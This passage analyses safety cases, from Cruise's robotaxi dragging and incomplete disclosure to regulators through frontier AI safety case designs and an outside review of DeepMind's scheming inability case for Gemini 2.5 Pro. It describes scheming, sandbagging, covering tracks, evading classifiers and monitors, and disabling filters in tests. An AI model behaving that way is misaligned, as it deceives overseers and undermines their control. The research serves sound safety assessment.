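The car moved off again one-twentieth of a second later. The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond by pulling over to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop intended to lower the risk of another crash. The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It could have gone on for 100 feet, but the software stopped it when her body made a wheel slip, which the software classified as a fault. She survived with severe injuries. Remote assistants in Arizona had connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already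 pulling over by then.

A safety case would cover the first impact mainly under hazard identification. Cruise staff later called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash an "insane hypothetical". Yet cars do hit people in neighbouring lanes. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. The technical investigators found no hardware or software fault in the Cruise car, so its problem was the kind of insufficiency that ISO 21448 addresses. Work on faults under ISO 26262 would not have been enough to find it.

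The dragging was a failure in the argument about safeguards. Pulling over reduces the danger from traffic behind, but it is safe only if the car has correctly located everyone nearby. The argument needed evidence that the car could do this in the seconds after a collision, when its sensors had a poor view of anything close to or under it. Koopman suggests that earlier cases of robotaxis stranded in traffic, and the resulting criticism, may have pushed Cruise towards moving the car quickly. If so, the company reduced one hazard but increased another. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that a brief wait for the remote assistants would have avoided the dragging. A safety driver would also have avoided it.

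Removing the safety driver was a decision to accept residual risk. Koopman thinks Cruise made that decision too early, because its cars had already repeatedly interfered with emergency crews. His judgement is partly hindsight, and regulators had approved driverless operation. But the incidents at one stage were directly relevant to whether Cruise should move to the next.

Cruise's failure to fully disclose the dragging began within a day of the crash. More than 100 of its people knew about the dragging by the time it briefed regulators and reporters on 3 October. Cruise showed city officials the full video and discussed it with them. The DMV said that Cruise had not told it about the dragging, which Quinn Emanuel attributed partly to a bad internet connection during the meeting and partly to nobody raising the subject. Cruise did not show NHTSA officials the full video at their meeting, and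 its first two written reports to the agency left out the dragging. Reporters saw a version of the video that ended at impact.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. On 2 November the company recalled 950 vehicles and sent NHTSA a report that included the dragging. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise later cut its workforce by 24%. Koopman argues that the handling of the information, more than the crash, was the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations.

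This episode concerns the monitoring that keeps a safety case valid after release. The dragging was a defeater for the claim that the car responds safely to a collision, and the regulators needed to know about it to judge whether the permits should stand. Cruise's managers also failed to reopen the case. They kept the fleet on the road after the crash, and the chief executive described the crash as an "extremely rare event", to be weighed against the overall driving record. But a good overall record is a poor reason to set aside a specific flaw that every car in the fleet shares.

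### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries adopted the same requirements in two votes, one under a 1958 treaty and one under a 1998 treaty. Under the 1958 treaty, a maker whose vehicle is approved in one participating country can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such provision. The 1958 treaty's version of the rules is UN Regulation No. 185, according to documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. A UN official told AFP that the rules were expected to take effect in January 2027, though WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had put the date at about a month after the vote.

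Manufacturers will need a safety case showing that the system can perform the whole driving task without unreasonable risk. They must support it with simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that the test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. Auditors examine the company's safety management. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the cars, report on their performance and record safety-relevant data. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests.

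The rules also require driverless cars to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This standard is stricter than the one in Waymo's crash comparison, whose human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo does use a model of a sober driver who is watching the road in its pre-release tests of collision avoidance. However, it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

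Because there is no single number to check, much depends on who assesses the case. In *Assessing a Safety Case*, Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2026) propose starting from the bottom, by rating each piece of evidence and the support for each claim. They accept that this is not conclusive by itself. In September, the UN was still revising its guidance on interpreting the rules. An October paper from the European Commission, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, names testing and evidence for the safety case among the areas that need more work.

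### From cars to software agents

Several of these methods suit software agents well. A developer can state an operational design domain for an agent, such as one company's test servers and no customer data, and narrow it when something goes wrong. Safety performance indicators are also easy to apply, since a developer can use logs to count how often an agent tried to open a file outside its task, whether or not any harm followed. Waymo put a safety specialist back on board when it moved its software to a new vehicle, and a developer who gives a model a new tool has at least as much reason to return to the previous stage.

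The main difference is that a driverless car has a fixed set of actions, while an AI agent that can execute code does not. The car can steer, accelerate, brake and signal, and a software update can change when it does these things but cannot add new actions. Its speed, weight and location limit the damage it can do. If the AI agent has the right passwords, it can affect machines in several countries at once.

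Traffic also changes slowly. Drivers follow the same rules from year to year, while a website or a company's internal software may change overnight. Roadworks change daily, and Waymo's software still failed to handle them, but even they use standard cones and signs. Few road users try to take control of a passing car, whereas an attacker can plant a prompt injection wherever an agent is likely to read it. Regulators have decades of police records showing how often human drivers crash per mile. Nobody keeps such records for office work, so the developer of an office agent has no human error rate to compare it with.

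Stopping is usually a safe fallback for a car, although less so in the fast lane of a freeway. Whether it is safe for an AI agent depends on the task. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new, and stopping it does not recall emails already sent. One advantage of software is that engineers can have an agent work on a copy of the data, keep backups, and hold its emails until a person approves them. The developer has to build these safeguards before release, and the safety case needs evidence that they work when the agent stops partway through a task.

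## The first safety case designs for general-purpose models

The researchers who designed the first safety cases for general-purpose models, in 2024, started from possible harm. Aircraft and car makers start from the job their system has to do, but a general-purpose model has no specific job. The researchers asked how a developer could show that a model would not help cause a catastrophe, whatever people used it for. Three papers set the pattern: a general framework in March, a proposal in October for using safety cases in decisions, and a detailed template in November for safety cases about cyber attacks.

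### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) introduced the framework, whose six steps are modelled on older techniques such as failure-mode-and-effects analysis. First, the developer describes everything it wants to release, including the models, the software around them and the people who review flagged outputs. Second, it turns "no catastrophe" into specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaving the company's servers. Third, it justifies its assumptions about the setting, for instance that customers who can retrain the model will follow the terms of service. Fourth, it divides the system into smaller parts, such as an agent and the classifier that checks its outputs. Fifth, it argues that no part is likely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Sixth, it argues the same for the parts acting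 together. The goal is a probability of catastrophe below some threshold, for example 0.1% over the period of the release.

The developer can choose from four types of argument for the last two steps. Clymer and colleagues illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is a baby (inability), is in jail (control), or never steals (trustworthiness), or if a reliable head of security vouches for its safety (deference).

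Developers making an inability argument claim that the model could not cause a catastrophe even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. If the model might be dangerous when free to act, they can instead make a control argument, which relies on safeguards that restrict and monitor it.

A trustworthiness argument holds that the model could do serious harm but consistently behaves well. Clymer and colleagues identify two obstacles, both of which weaken the assumption behind staged testing. First, conditions after release may differ from those in the tests, since users may together put far more effort than the testers did into finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Second, an input that makes the model behave terribly may be too rare to turn up in testing but still occur among millions of users.

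A deference argument relies on an AI adviser whose judgement about safety is at least as good as a human expert's. The developer first has to show that the adviser is trustworthy.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four types in this order as models improved. They rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful models, and none scored full marks on all three.

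Inability arguments were the most practical in 2024, and they suit a model with no fixed use. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon under any conditions, its developer does not need to know what people will use it for or which tools they will connect. But the developer needs a good list of the ways to cause a catastrophe, and has to argue that its testers are about as good at finding them as real attackers would be.

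### From safety case to decision

Buhl and colleagues describe how a safety case could inform a decision such as whether to release a model. The developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and both the case and the reviewer's findings go to the decision-maker, which could be the company's board or a regulator. Within a company, different teams should write and review the case.

Many developers already have a safety framework, a company-wide policy that sets capability thresholds and lists the precautions a model needs once it crosses them. A safety case could argue that a particular model stays below every threshold. Buhl and colleagues say the case must also explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough.

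One early sketch of a safety case covers a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people below one in 10 million per year. Nobody could verify that by observation, since the 3/*n* rule would require 30 million years of use without such an event. The sketch instead relies on an inability argument, with a buffer for a year of expected improvement in prompts and supporting software. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer has to write a new case.

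Buhl and colleagues concede that assessing every risk scenario individually is virtually impossible for a model released for open-ended use. They suggest that developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead of for general release. They also warn decision-makers not to rely on early safety cases until the methods are more robust.

### The cyber attack template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues worked out an inability argument for cyber attacks. They came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Their claim is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. They set no numerical threshold because a number would suggest more precision than anyone could achieve. They then divide cyber attacks into conventional and novel ones.

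For conventional attacks, the developer starts with risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert" uses the AI model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The risk would be unacceptable if the AI model let this person perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled attacker.

The developer needs to test only the easiest risk models. If the AI model cannot help with those, it probably cannot help with harder attacks either. This inference is weaker for AI than for people, because a model may fail at something people find easy and succeed at something they find hard. Goemans and colleagues also list the defeater that governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may not know which attacks are easiest. Working with national cybersecurity agencies would help.

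The developer tests the example with proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that call for similar skills, because nobody can let a novice attack a power station as a test. The template uses "capture the flag" challenges, where the player must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. Scoring is simple because the player either finds the string or does not.

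A score is hard to interpret until the developer knows how people perform on the same challenges. Suppose that non-experts with only an internet search engine solve 10 challenges out of 100, and apprentices solve 30. If non-experts solve 18 with the model's help, the claim holds, but if they solve 35, it fails. The comparison is imperfect because volunteers in a study may be less determined than criminals, and a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to choose challenges the model does badly on. Separate scores for finding and exploiting flaws may also fail to show what the model can do when it combines the two skills.

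The last step is to evaluate the model, which testers can do by studying people who use it through a chat window or by running it as an agent that attempts the challenges. The agent test matters because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that is more capable than the attacker would be using a chatbot.

A low score is convincing only if the testers have brought out the model's full abilities. For the most demanding risk models, they should refine the prompts, add tools such as a web browser, and train the model further on worked examples until the gains become small. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, though Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely for the models of 2024. Further training can help to reveal hidden abilities, but a hostile government might have better training data than the testers. Goemans and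 colleagues therefore propose setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin for abilities the testers miss.

If every step holds, the low scores show that the model is bad at the proxy tasks and therefore cannot turn a non-expert into an apprentice-level attacker, which supports the claim about conventional attacks.

Novel attacks don't fit this scheme, because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of. For these, the template relies on evidence that the developer monitors the model and the wider threat, will revise the safety case if a new risk appears, and can take the model offline quickly in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters: the harm may come faster than the monitoring can catch it, and the developer has strong incentives to keep the product on the market. Taking the model offline is also useless if the developer has published the weights, since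 other people will have copies.

### What happened to inability arguments

The researchers who proposed inability arguments expected them to stop working as models became more capable. Clymer and colleagues rated the arguments' usefulness for more powerful models as "weak", because a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities. Buhl and colleagues predicted that models would eventually cross the thresholds and that developers would then need other arguments, for which the methods were much less developed.

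Google DeepMind later made an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The strongest models of 2026 can find and exploit flaws in real software, so their developers can no longer argue inability for cyber attacks and have to argue from safeguards or from the model's behaviour. Research had already moved in that direction. A list compiled by Feakins and colleagues includes 2025 sketches based on safeguards against misuse, on control, and on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help people judge their answers.

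An inability argument doesn't depend on context. Once a developer can no longer make that argument and has to rely on safeguards, it again has to know how people will use the model, because a safeguard works only for particular users, tools and monitoring.

The cyber template also left out models that act on their own. It covered models that help human attackers and left autonomous ones for future research because that threat was still speculative. Tool access makes this gap more serious, since an agent that can execute code can damage a computer system without any human attacker.

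### The critique from York

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that these designs are called safety cases but leave out too much of the established method. The 2024 papers recommend safety cases partly because other dangerous industries use them. If AI researchers leave out the techniques those industries rely on, the industries' experience is no longer a reason to expect AI safety cases to work.

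Their main complaint is that the AI designs start from a finished model and justify releasing it on the grounds that tests have not found a problem. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and flying it without a crash is only part of the argument that it is safe. A comparable case for an AI model would cover decisions such as choosing the training data, or not building a model whose reasoning is harder for people to read.

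Feakins and colleagues also find the hazard analysis inconsistent, though not entirely missing. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe by its size, for example thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned an unintended goal in training counts as dangerous only once the expected damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. A definition based on catastrophes can also leave out lesser harms, such as the psychological effects of a chatbot that flatters its users.

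Another complaint is that the cyber template attaches evidence to its claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument in between. An argument can be left out where the step from evidence to claim is obvious, and the York group's own diagram also places evidence directly under its lowest claims. But here the step is not obvious. A monitoring plan and an emergency procedure might show that the developer would notice an attack and respond, but that is different from showing that there is no risk, and an explicit argument would have exposed the difference.

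The York group objects to two of Clymer and colleagues' recommendations to regulators. One is to turn parts of safety cases into fixed standards, which the York group thinks gives up the flexibility that safety cases are meant to provide. The other is to have independent experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that the regulator hears both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that the British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them. But the authorities rejected Haddon-Cave's new name for the operator's own document, which is weak evidence against having somebody else write an opposing one.

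### The argument they build instead

Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative in Goal Structuring Notation. The top-level claim is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument below it addresses two hazardous events: the model helping somebody make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but pursues others. For each event, the argument covers measures during development, at release and afterwards, with evidence for each measure.

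They also work through the weapons hazard as an engineer would. The model learns about weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove everything relevant. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named owner then has to accept or reduce the residual risk and consider side effects, since training on human feedback can make a model more likely to flatter users.

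This is a clearer account than the cyber template's of how risk falls from step to step. But the evidence comes from published research on various models, so it does not show that any particular model is safe. The two events are only examples, and Feakins and colleagues accept that it is still unclear which events a case for a general-purpose model should include. Their method does not solve the problem of bounded function.

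### Replies to the critique

The 2024 papers had already addressed some of this. Clymer and colleagues wanted auditors to keep monitoring a released system and to revoke its approval if new evidence undermined the case. Buhl and colleagues described a "living document" that the developer starts during development, uses to choose safeguards such as filtering the training data, and updates after release when somebody finds a new jailbreak. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge these discussions but consider them too brief.

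These researchers deliberately covered a narrow range of hazards because they were writing about catastrophic harm. Goemans and colleagues present their template as one branch of a full safety case and mark the rest as outside its scope. *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) lists gaps in the method as open research questions. According to the York group, these include which notation to use and what the top-level claim should be. The York group still thinks the paper gives too little detail about development. The group also disagrees with its suggestion that arguments about a company's culture are relevant only to less capable systems, because powerful and opaque models may need a careful organisation even more.

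The complaint about timing is weaker against inability arguments than against the others. If thorough tests show that a model cannot exploit a software flaw, how the developer trained it matters little. But a developer who claims that a capable model will behave well has to explain what in its training makes that likely, and tests of the finished model can provide only part of that explanation.

### Greenblatt's objection

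Ryan Greenblatt raised a different problem in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). People who write a safety case have to argue that a model is safe, and Greenblatt expects this to distort their judgement, especially if everyone knows that the company will probably go ahead even without a good case. Haddon-Cave made a similar criticism of the Nimrod safety case.

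Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports. A report would collect the evidence for and against serious risk, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees, but would not have to reach a conclusion. Outside experts with no financial conflict of interest would review both the report and anything the company removed before publication.

Greenblatt also sets out the obvious counterargument, that safety cases put the burden of proof on developers. When evidence is scarce, a company that has to make a safety case may fail and have to stop, while the same company could publish a risk report that finds no compelling evidence of danger and carry on. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers, but expects them to respond with bad safety cases, and doubts that pointing out the flaws would be enough to stop a release. *Should the AI safety community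 prioritize safety cases* quotes Greenblatt's prediction, from another post, that safety cases would have relatively small effects on companies' behaviour, especially at the less responsible ones.

Safety cases and risk reports are compatible. Greenblatt suggests that a developer could include a safety case in its risk report for reviewers to criticise. Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024 and has since adopted risk reports. The first is 104 pages long, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

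### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues, also based mainly at York, begin with the whole system in its setting. Their BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument has three layers. The top layer concerns whether using the system is ethically acceptable, including who benefits and who bears the risk. The middle layer covers the safety of the complete system, with its people, equipment and other software, within and outside its intended operating conditions. The bottom layer covers the AI model.

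One of their examples, a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, shows how the layers connect. A sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can seriously harm a patient. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of 2,160 cases, whereas clinicians had made such a change in 3%. The researchers added a training penalty for dose changes of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which grew with the excess, and gave the model information about relative dose changes. The retrained model recommended a large change in 8% of cases. A hospital could trace the danger to the patient to a particular term in the training formula.

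The chain depends on knowing what the model is for. For a general-purpose model, Habli and colleagues adapt the four categories from Clymer and colleagues. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model cannot use it to cause an unacceptable outcome or that some control reduces the risk. Some behaviour, such as hiding abilities during tests, is worrying in any setting, and the developer should show with high confidence that the model does not do it. Habli and colleagues judge the model itself safe or unsafe only once somebody has defined the setting.

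This works well for a hospital that buys a model to summarise patient records, but it is less helpful to a company that releases an agent with a browser and code execution to the public. That company has built the complete system as well as the model, and no later buyer will narrow its use.

### Reusable templates

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to make such arguments easier to assemble. They reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related methods, and sorted the parts of a safety case into types of claim, argument and evidence that developers can combine in templates. Their results partly support the York critique. At most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring and decisions after release. Many relied on the claim that a system was no worse than some baseline, without establishing whether the baseline was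 safe. The templates therefore require the developer to state any threshold or comparison, the standard the evidence must meet, and the changes that would require a new assessment.

General-purpose models have no fixed use, so Lee and colleagues attach conditions to the safety claim. A developer might claim only that a system is safe for summarising documents in approved offices, or that it is safe within tested limits and stops or hands over to a person when it leaves them. Other claims depend on what the system can do, for example that it has no route to the internet or that it can run only approved tools in an isolated environment.

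Lee and colleagues separate limits that the surrounding software enforces from limits that come from the model's training. Engineers can inspect a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but they have to test a learned refusal to see whether someone can talk the model out of it.

Claims about approved tools suit agents well, because the developer can check them without predicting everything users will ask for. They are much less useful if the approved tools include code execution, because the developer then also has to show which files, accounts and networks code run by the model can reach.

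## Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its outside review

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. The argument is about scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Eleven months later, outside reviewers assessed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They thought it was clearer than most of what AI companies publish about safety, but not good enough to justify deploying a model that could do severe harm.

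### The argument, claim by claim

The safety case's top-level claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm when used inside DeepMind, even if its aims differed from what its developers intended. DeepMind considered three ways such harm might start: the model could sabotage code, sabotage research, or steer people into bad decisions.

Two claims support the conclusion. The first is that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth, the ability to get around oversight, and the other is situational awareness, the ability to work out and use details of the setting it runs in. The second claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. With H for severe harm, S for enough stealth and A for enough awareness, the argument is:

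H ⇒ (S and A); not S, or not A; therefore not H.

The logic is valid, so the case is as strong as its two premises. Because of the "or", the conclusion would still hold if DeepMind were wrong about one of the abilities. But the same problem could invalidate both sets of tests, since a model that deliberately did badly on the stealth tests could do the same on the awareness tests.

DeepMind set its threshold for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. It reasoned that companies' oversight of their employees has been enough to stop all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do either. Barrett and colleagues point out that this argument assumes that ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, that companies will watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch people, and that AI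 agents are enough like people for the comparison to hold.

The threshold for situational awareness was only a "basic" level. A model that doesn't know who checks its work, or what it has access to, can hardly plan around the checks. DeepMind described the support for this claim as expert consensus, citing one work by Ajeya Cotra and another by Richard Ngo and colleagues.

DeepMind's argument isn't a pure inability argument, which in Clymer and colleagues' scheme would hold even for a model on unmonitored servers. It depends on people watching the model, so it needs some of the evidence that a control argument would need. The reviewers noticed this confusion on their first reading but did not have time to develop the point.

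### The tests

DeepMind tested stealth with five tasks in which testers gave the model a devious goal to achieve without arousing suspicion. In one, the model handled customer-support tickets and could resolve more of them by cheating, as long as an overseer did not catch it. In another it had to cover its tracks, and in a third it had to get forbidden content past an automated classifier. DeepMind compared the model's scores with those of people who did the same tasks.

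Eleven tasks tested situational awareness. The model worked as an agent on a Linux computer and had to identify something about its own setup. For example, it might have to switch off a filter for swear words before it could write an angry email. To pass, it had to succeed in a certain share of its attempts. DeepMind called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

The model's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025), gives results from 50 attempts per task, using software that prompted the model to reason and reflect. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth tasks and two of the eleven awareness tasks. It succeeded about 44% of the time at sabotaging a decision and about 35% of the time at a task called Oversight Pattern, similar to human performance. Its best awareness result was 42%, on a task where it had to give itself access to a disabled tool, and it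 never succeeded on eight of the awareness tasks. Comanici and colleagues concluded that the model was not good enough at stealth or awareness to undermine human control.

The lack of any success on eight tasks is evidence of weakness, but 50 attempts is a small number. By the 3/*n* rule used for aircraft software, 50 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. An agent that met such a situation 1,000 times at work could then succeed about 60 times. Most of those successes would do no harm by themselves, but a model that achieved them could not be called incapable.

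An external group also tested the model for scheming. It judged the model about as capable of scheming as others it had tested, and not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm by scheming. DeepMind ran its own tests on a preview version from March, while the external group tested one from May. DeepMind applied its conclusion to versions up to 17 June, so it assumed that later training had not changed the result.

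### How the reviewers worked

Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid influencing the others. They then divided up the work of checking the logic, reading the cited literature, modelling the system and looking for routes to harm. They had limited contact with DeepMind, unlike the evaluation group METR in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

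They used the Assurance 2.0 method (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which keeps the claims, arguments and evidence of Adelard's notation but restricts how an author may connect them. It allows five kinds of argument step, each with conditions that the author has to justify. For example, an author who splits a claim about a whole system into claims about its parts has to explain why the list of parts is complete. The steps should be deductive wherever possible, so that a reader who accepts the lower claims has to accept the one above.

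The author and the reviewers then search for defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. For example, a disaster caused by someone under ordinary oversight would rebut the claim that such people can't cause one. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true. For example, the possibility that a model failed a test on purpose would undercut the test as evidence that the model lacks the ability. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend writing counter-cases, which are full arguments against the original conclusion.

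Barrett and colleagues wrote three arguments that DeepMind had not shown Gemini 2.5 Pro to be incapable of causing severe harm. They did not try to prove that it would cause such harm. In the first two, they criticized the use of the test results and the reliance on human oversight. In the third, they argued that tests of a finished model are never enough without evidence about the company that makes it, including how it controls changes to the model and who can stop a release. The York group had made much the same complaint about the 2024 designs.

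### What the case covered

Many of the reviewers' objections concern the scope of the case, and they arise before any test result matters.

DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had described it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers could not assess a claim about an unspecified amount of harm, so they defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

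The paper also did not specify whether "Model X" meant the language model alone or the model with its scaffolding (the software that runs it as an agent), memory and tools. The reviewers wrote their own description of a realistic deployment. Its eleven components included the language model, the software that assembles its prompts, a stored memory, a gateway to tools, access controls, monitors, logs, and the people who assign and check the work. DeepMind did test the model as an agent with some scaffolding, so the reviewers are slightly unfair when they say it tested only the language model. But an outside reader could not tell how closely the test setup resembled the software and tools the model would have in deployment, which any customer building on the safety case would also need to know.

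"Internal deployment" was just as vague. It might mean one team, all of Google DeepMind, or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android, Chrome and a large cloud business. A model that edits one laboratory's research code can do much less damage than one that edits software updates for billions of phones. On the three scales that car makers use, the reviewers rated the severity as high, the exposure as possibly very wide, and the controllability as doubtful because scheming is covert by definition. They argue that this combination would require the most demanding level of evidence in a car or an aircraft.

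The case was meant to cover "immediate successors" of the tested models for four months, but DeepMind did not tie this period to anything measurable. The model was safe because it lacked certain abilities, some of which DeepMind was working to improve. An agent is more useful if it understands the system it is working in, and better planning and a better grasp of what people are thinking also help it act stealthily. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to say what behaviour would show that the case had expired.

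The model card (a summary of the model's uses, tests and limits) cited the safety case, but the outside reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on it in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it as research. They listed 14 possible purposes for it, including supporting a deployment decision, setting an industry standard and heading off regulation.

### Whether severe harm requires stealth

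The safety case depends heavily on its first premise, that severe harm requires both abilities. If that premise is false, a low score on the tests gives little assurance of safety. In its diagram, DeepMind claimed that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and promised "threat modelling and examples" in support. The reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph comparing AI agents with employees, and they offered two counter-examples.

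On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both companies had privileged access to important systems, and it took no deception for one bad change to get past each company's ordinary checks.

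These events count most strongly against the top-level claim as DeepMind worded it. As the reviewers understood it, DeepMind made the claim broad on purpose because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, a disastrous change that passes ordinary checks is a direct counterexample, whatever caused it. The Knight Capital loss is a weaker counterexample because it was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold.

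The accidents are weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage. Engineers make enormous numbers of changes and very few end in disaster, so an accident does not show that somebody could cause one at will. A saboteur would need to know which change would do the damage and how to get it through. That requires knowledge of the surroundings, so the accidents do little to weaken the claim about situational awareness. They do cast doubt on the very high bar for stealth. If a harmful change looks like an honest mistake, the saboteur has little to hide except the intention, and hiding that probably takes less skill than the best human deceivers have.

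The review mentions a case closer to scheming but does not examine it. A trader at the French bank Société Générale deliberately concealed unauthorised positions that cost the bank about €4.9 billion in January 2008, well above the threshold. DeepMind could reply that the trader knew the bank's controls from an earlier job and was unusually good at evading them, which would fit its claim.

The reviewers' other objection, which matters more for models with tools, is that the deployment can supply part of what the model lacks. If an engineer puts the network layout and a set of passwords into the prompt, the model does not have to discover them. If the software lets the model chain many small actions, each may look harmless to a monitor even though the sequence is not. A model that scores badly on both sets of tests might therefore still be dangerous if the deployment gives it enough help.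 The reviewers wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities, because showing only that it lacks awareness is not enough if the deployment can make up for that.

The reviewers also read the works DeepMind had cited as expert consensus. Cotra's paper supports the view that a scheming model needs some situational awareness, but does not say how much. Ngo and colleagues also describe failures that require no situational awareness, such as a model that learns to exploit flaws in how its trainers score it. DeepMind cited the part of their paper that supported its premise and left out the part about these failures.

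### What the test results support

Two reviewers weighed the second premise by asking how much more likely the results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without an ability would fail a test 90% of the time, and a model with the ability would fail it 60% of the time because the test is awkward. A failure is then only one and a half times as likely without the ability as with it, so it shifts even odds to three to two that the ability is missing. The reviewers reported their conclusions in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

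| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro or its tests | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model does worse on them than people do | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| A model that fails them lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks enough situational awareness | Weak |

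The results are weaker evidence about how the model would behave in a workplace than about how it behaves in the tests. The reviewers found the tasks about covering tracks and evading a classifier most informative, because a really stealthy model should have done much better on them. They counted the results on sabotaging decisions and on Oversight Pattern as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. The remaining task required long-term planning, so a stealthy model that planned badly would also have failed it.

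The reviewers counted only about three distinct tests among the eleven awareness tasks, because nine check whether the model notices that it must edit a configuration file. The other two concern a broken tool and information in a log. All the tasks took place in a single session, although an agent with a memory could learn about its surroundings over weeks. A model might also understand its situation but fail because it lacks persistence or skill with the tools, or because it chooses not to act. DeepMind acknowledged that the model could have underperformed on purpose, but the reviewers said the company did nothing to rule this out.

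### How fair the review is

Much of this criticism was possible because DeepMind published its argument as a diagram, made the tests public and listed its own doubts. DeepMind had already named ten of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list. These include the possibilities that a model acts too fast for people to follow, that companies oversee AI less strictly to save money, and that the human scores, which came from very few people, are unreliable. Barrett and colleagues call the case an excellent example to work on and say that its gaps reflect the state of the field.

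The reviewers also judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they acknowledged that it might have been a research paper. By that standard, a case with unanswered defeaters is incomplete. This is reasonable for a nuclear plant, whose operator has to deal with every known problem before starting up. But when publication is voluntary, a company that doesn't disclose its doubts will appear to have fewer of them. The reviewers knew that their criticism might discourage other developers from publishing.

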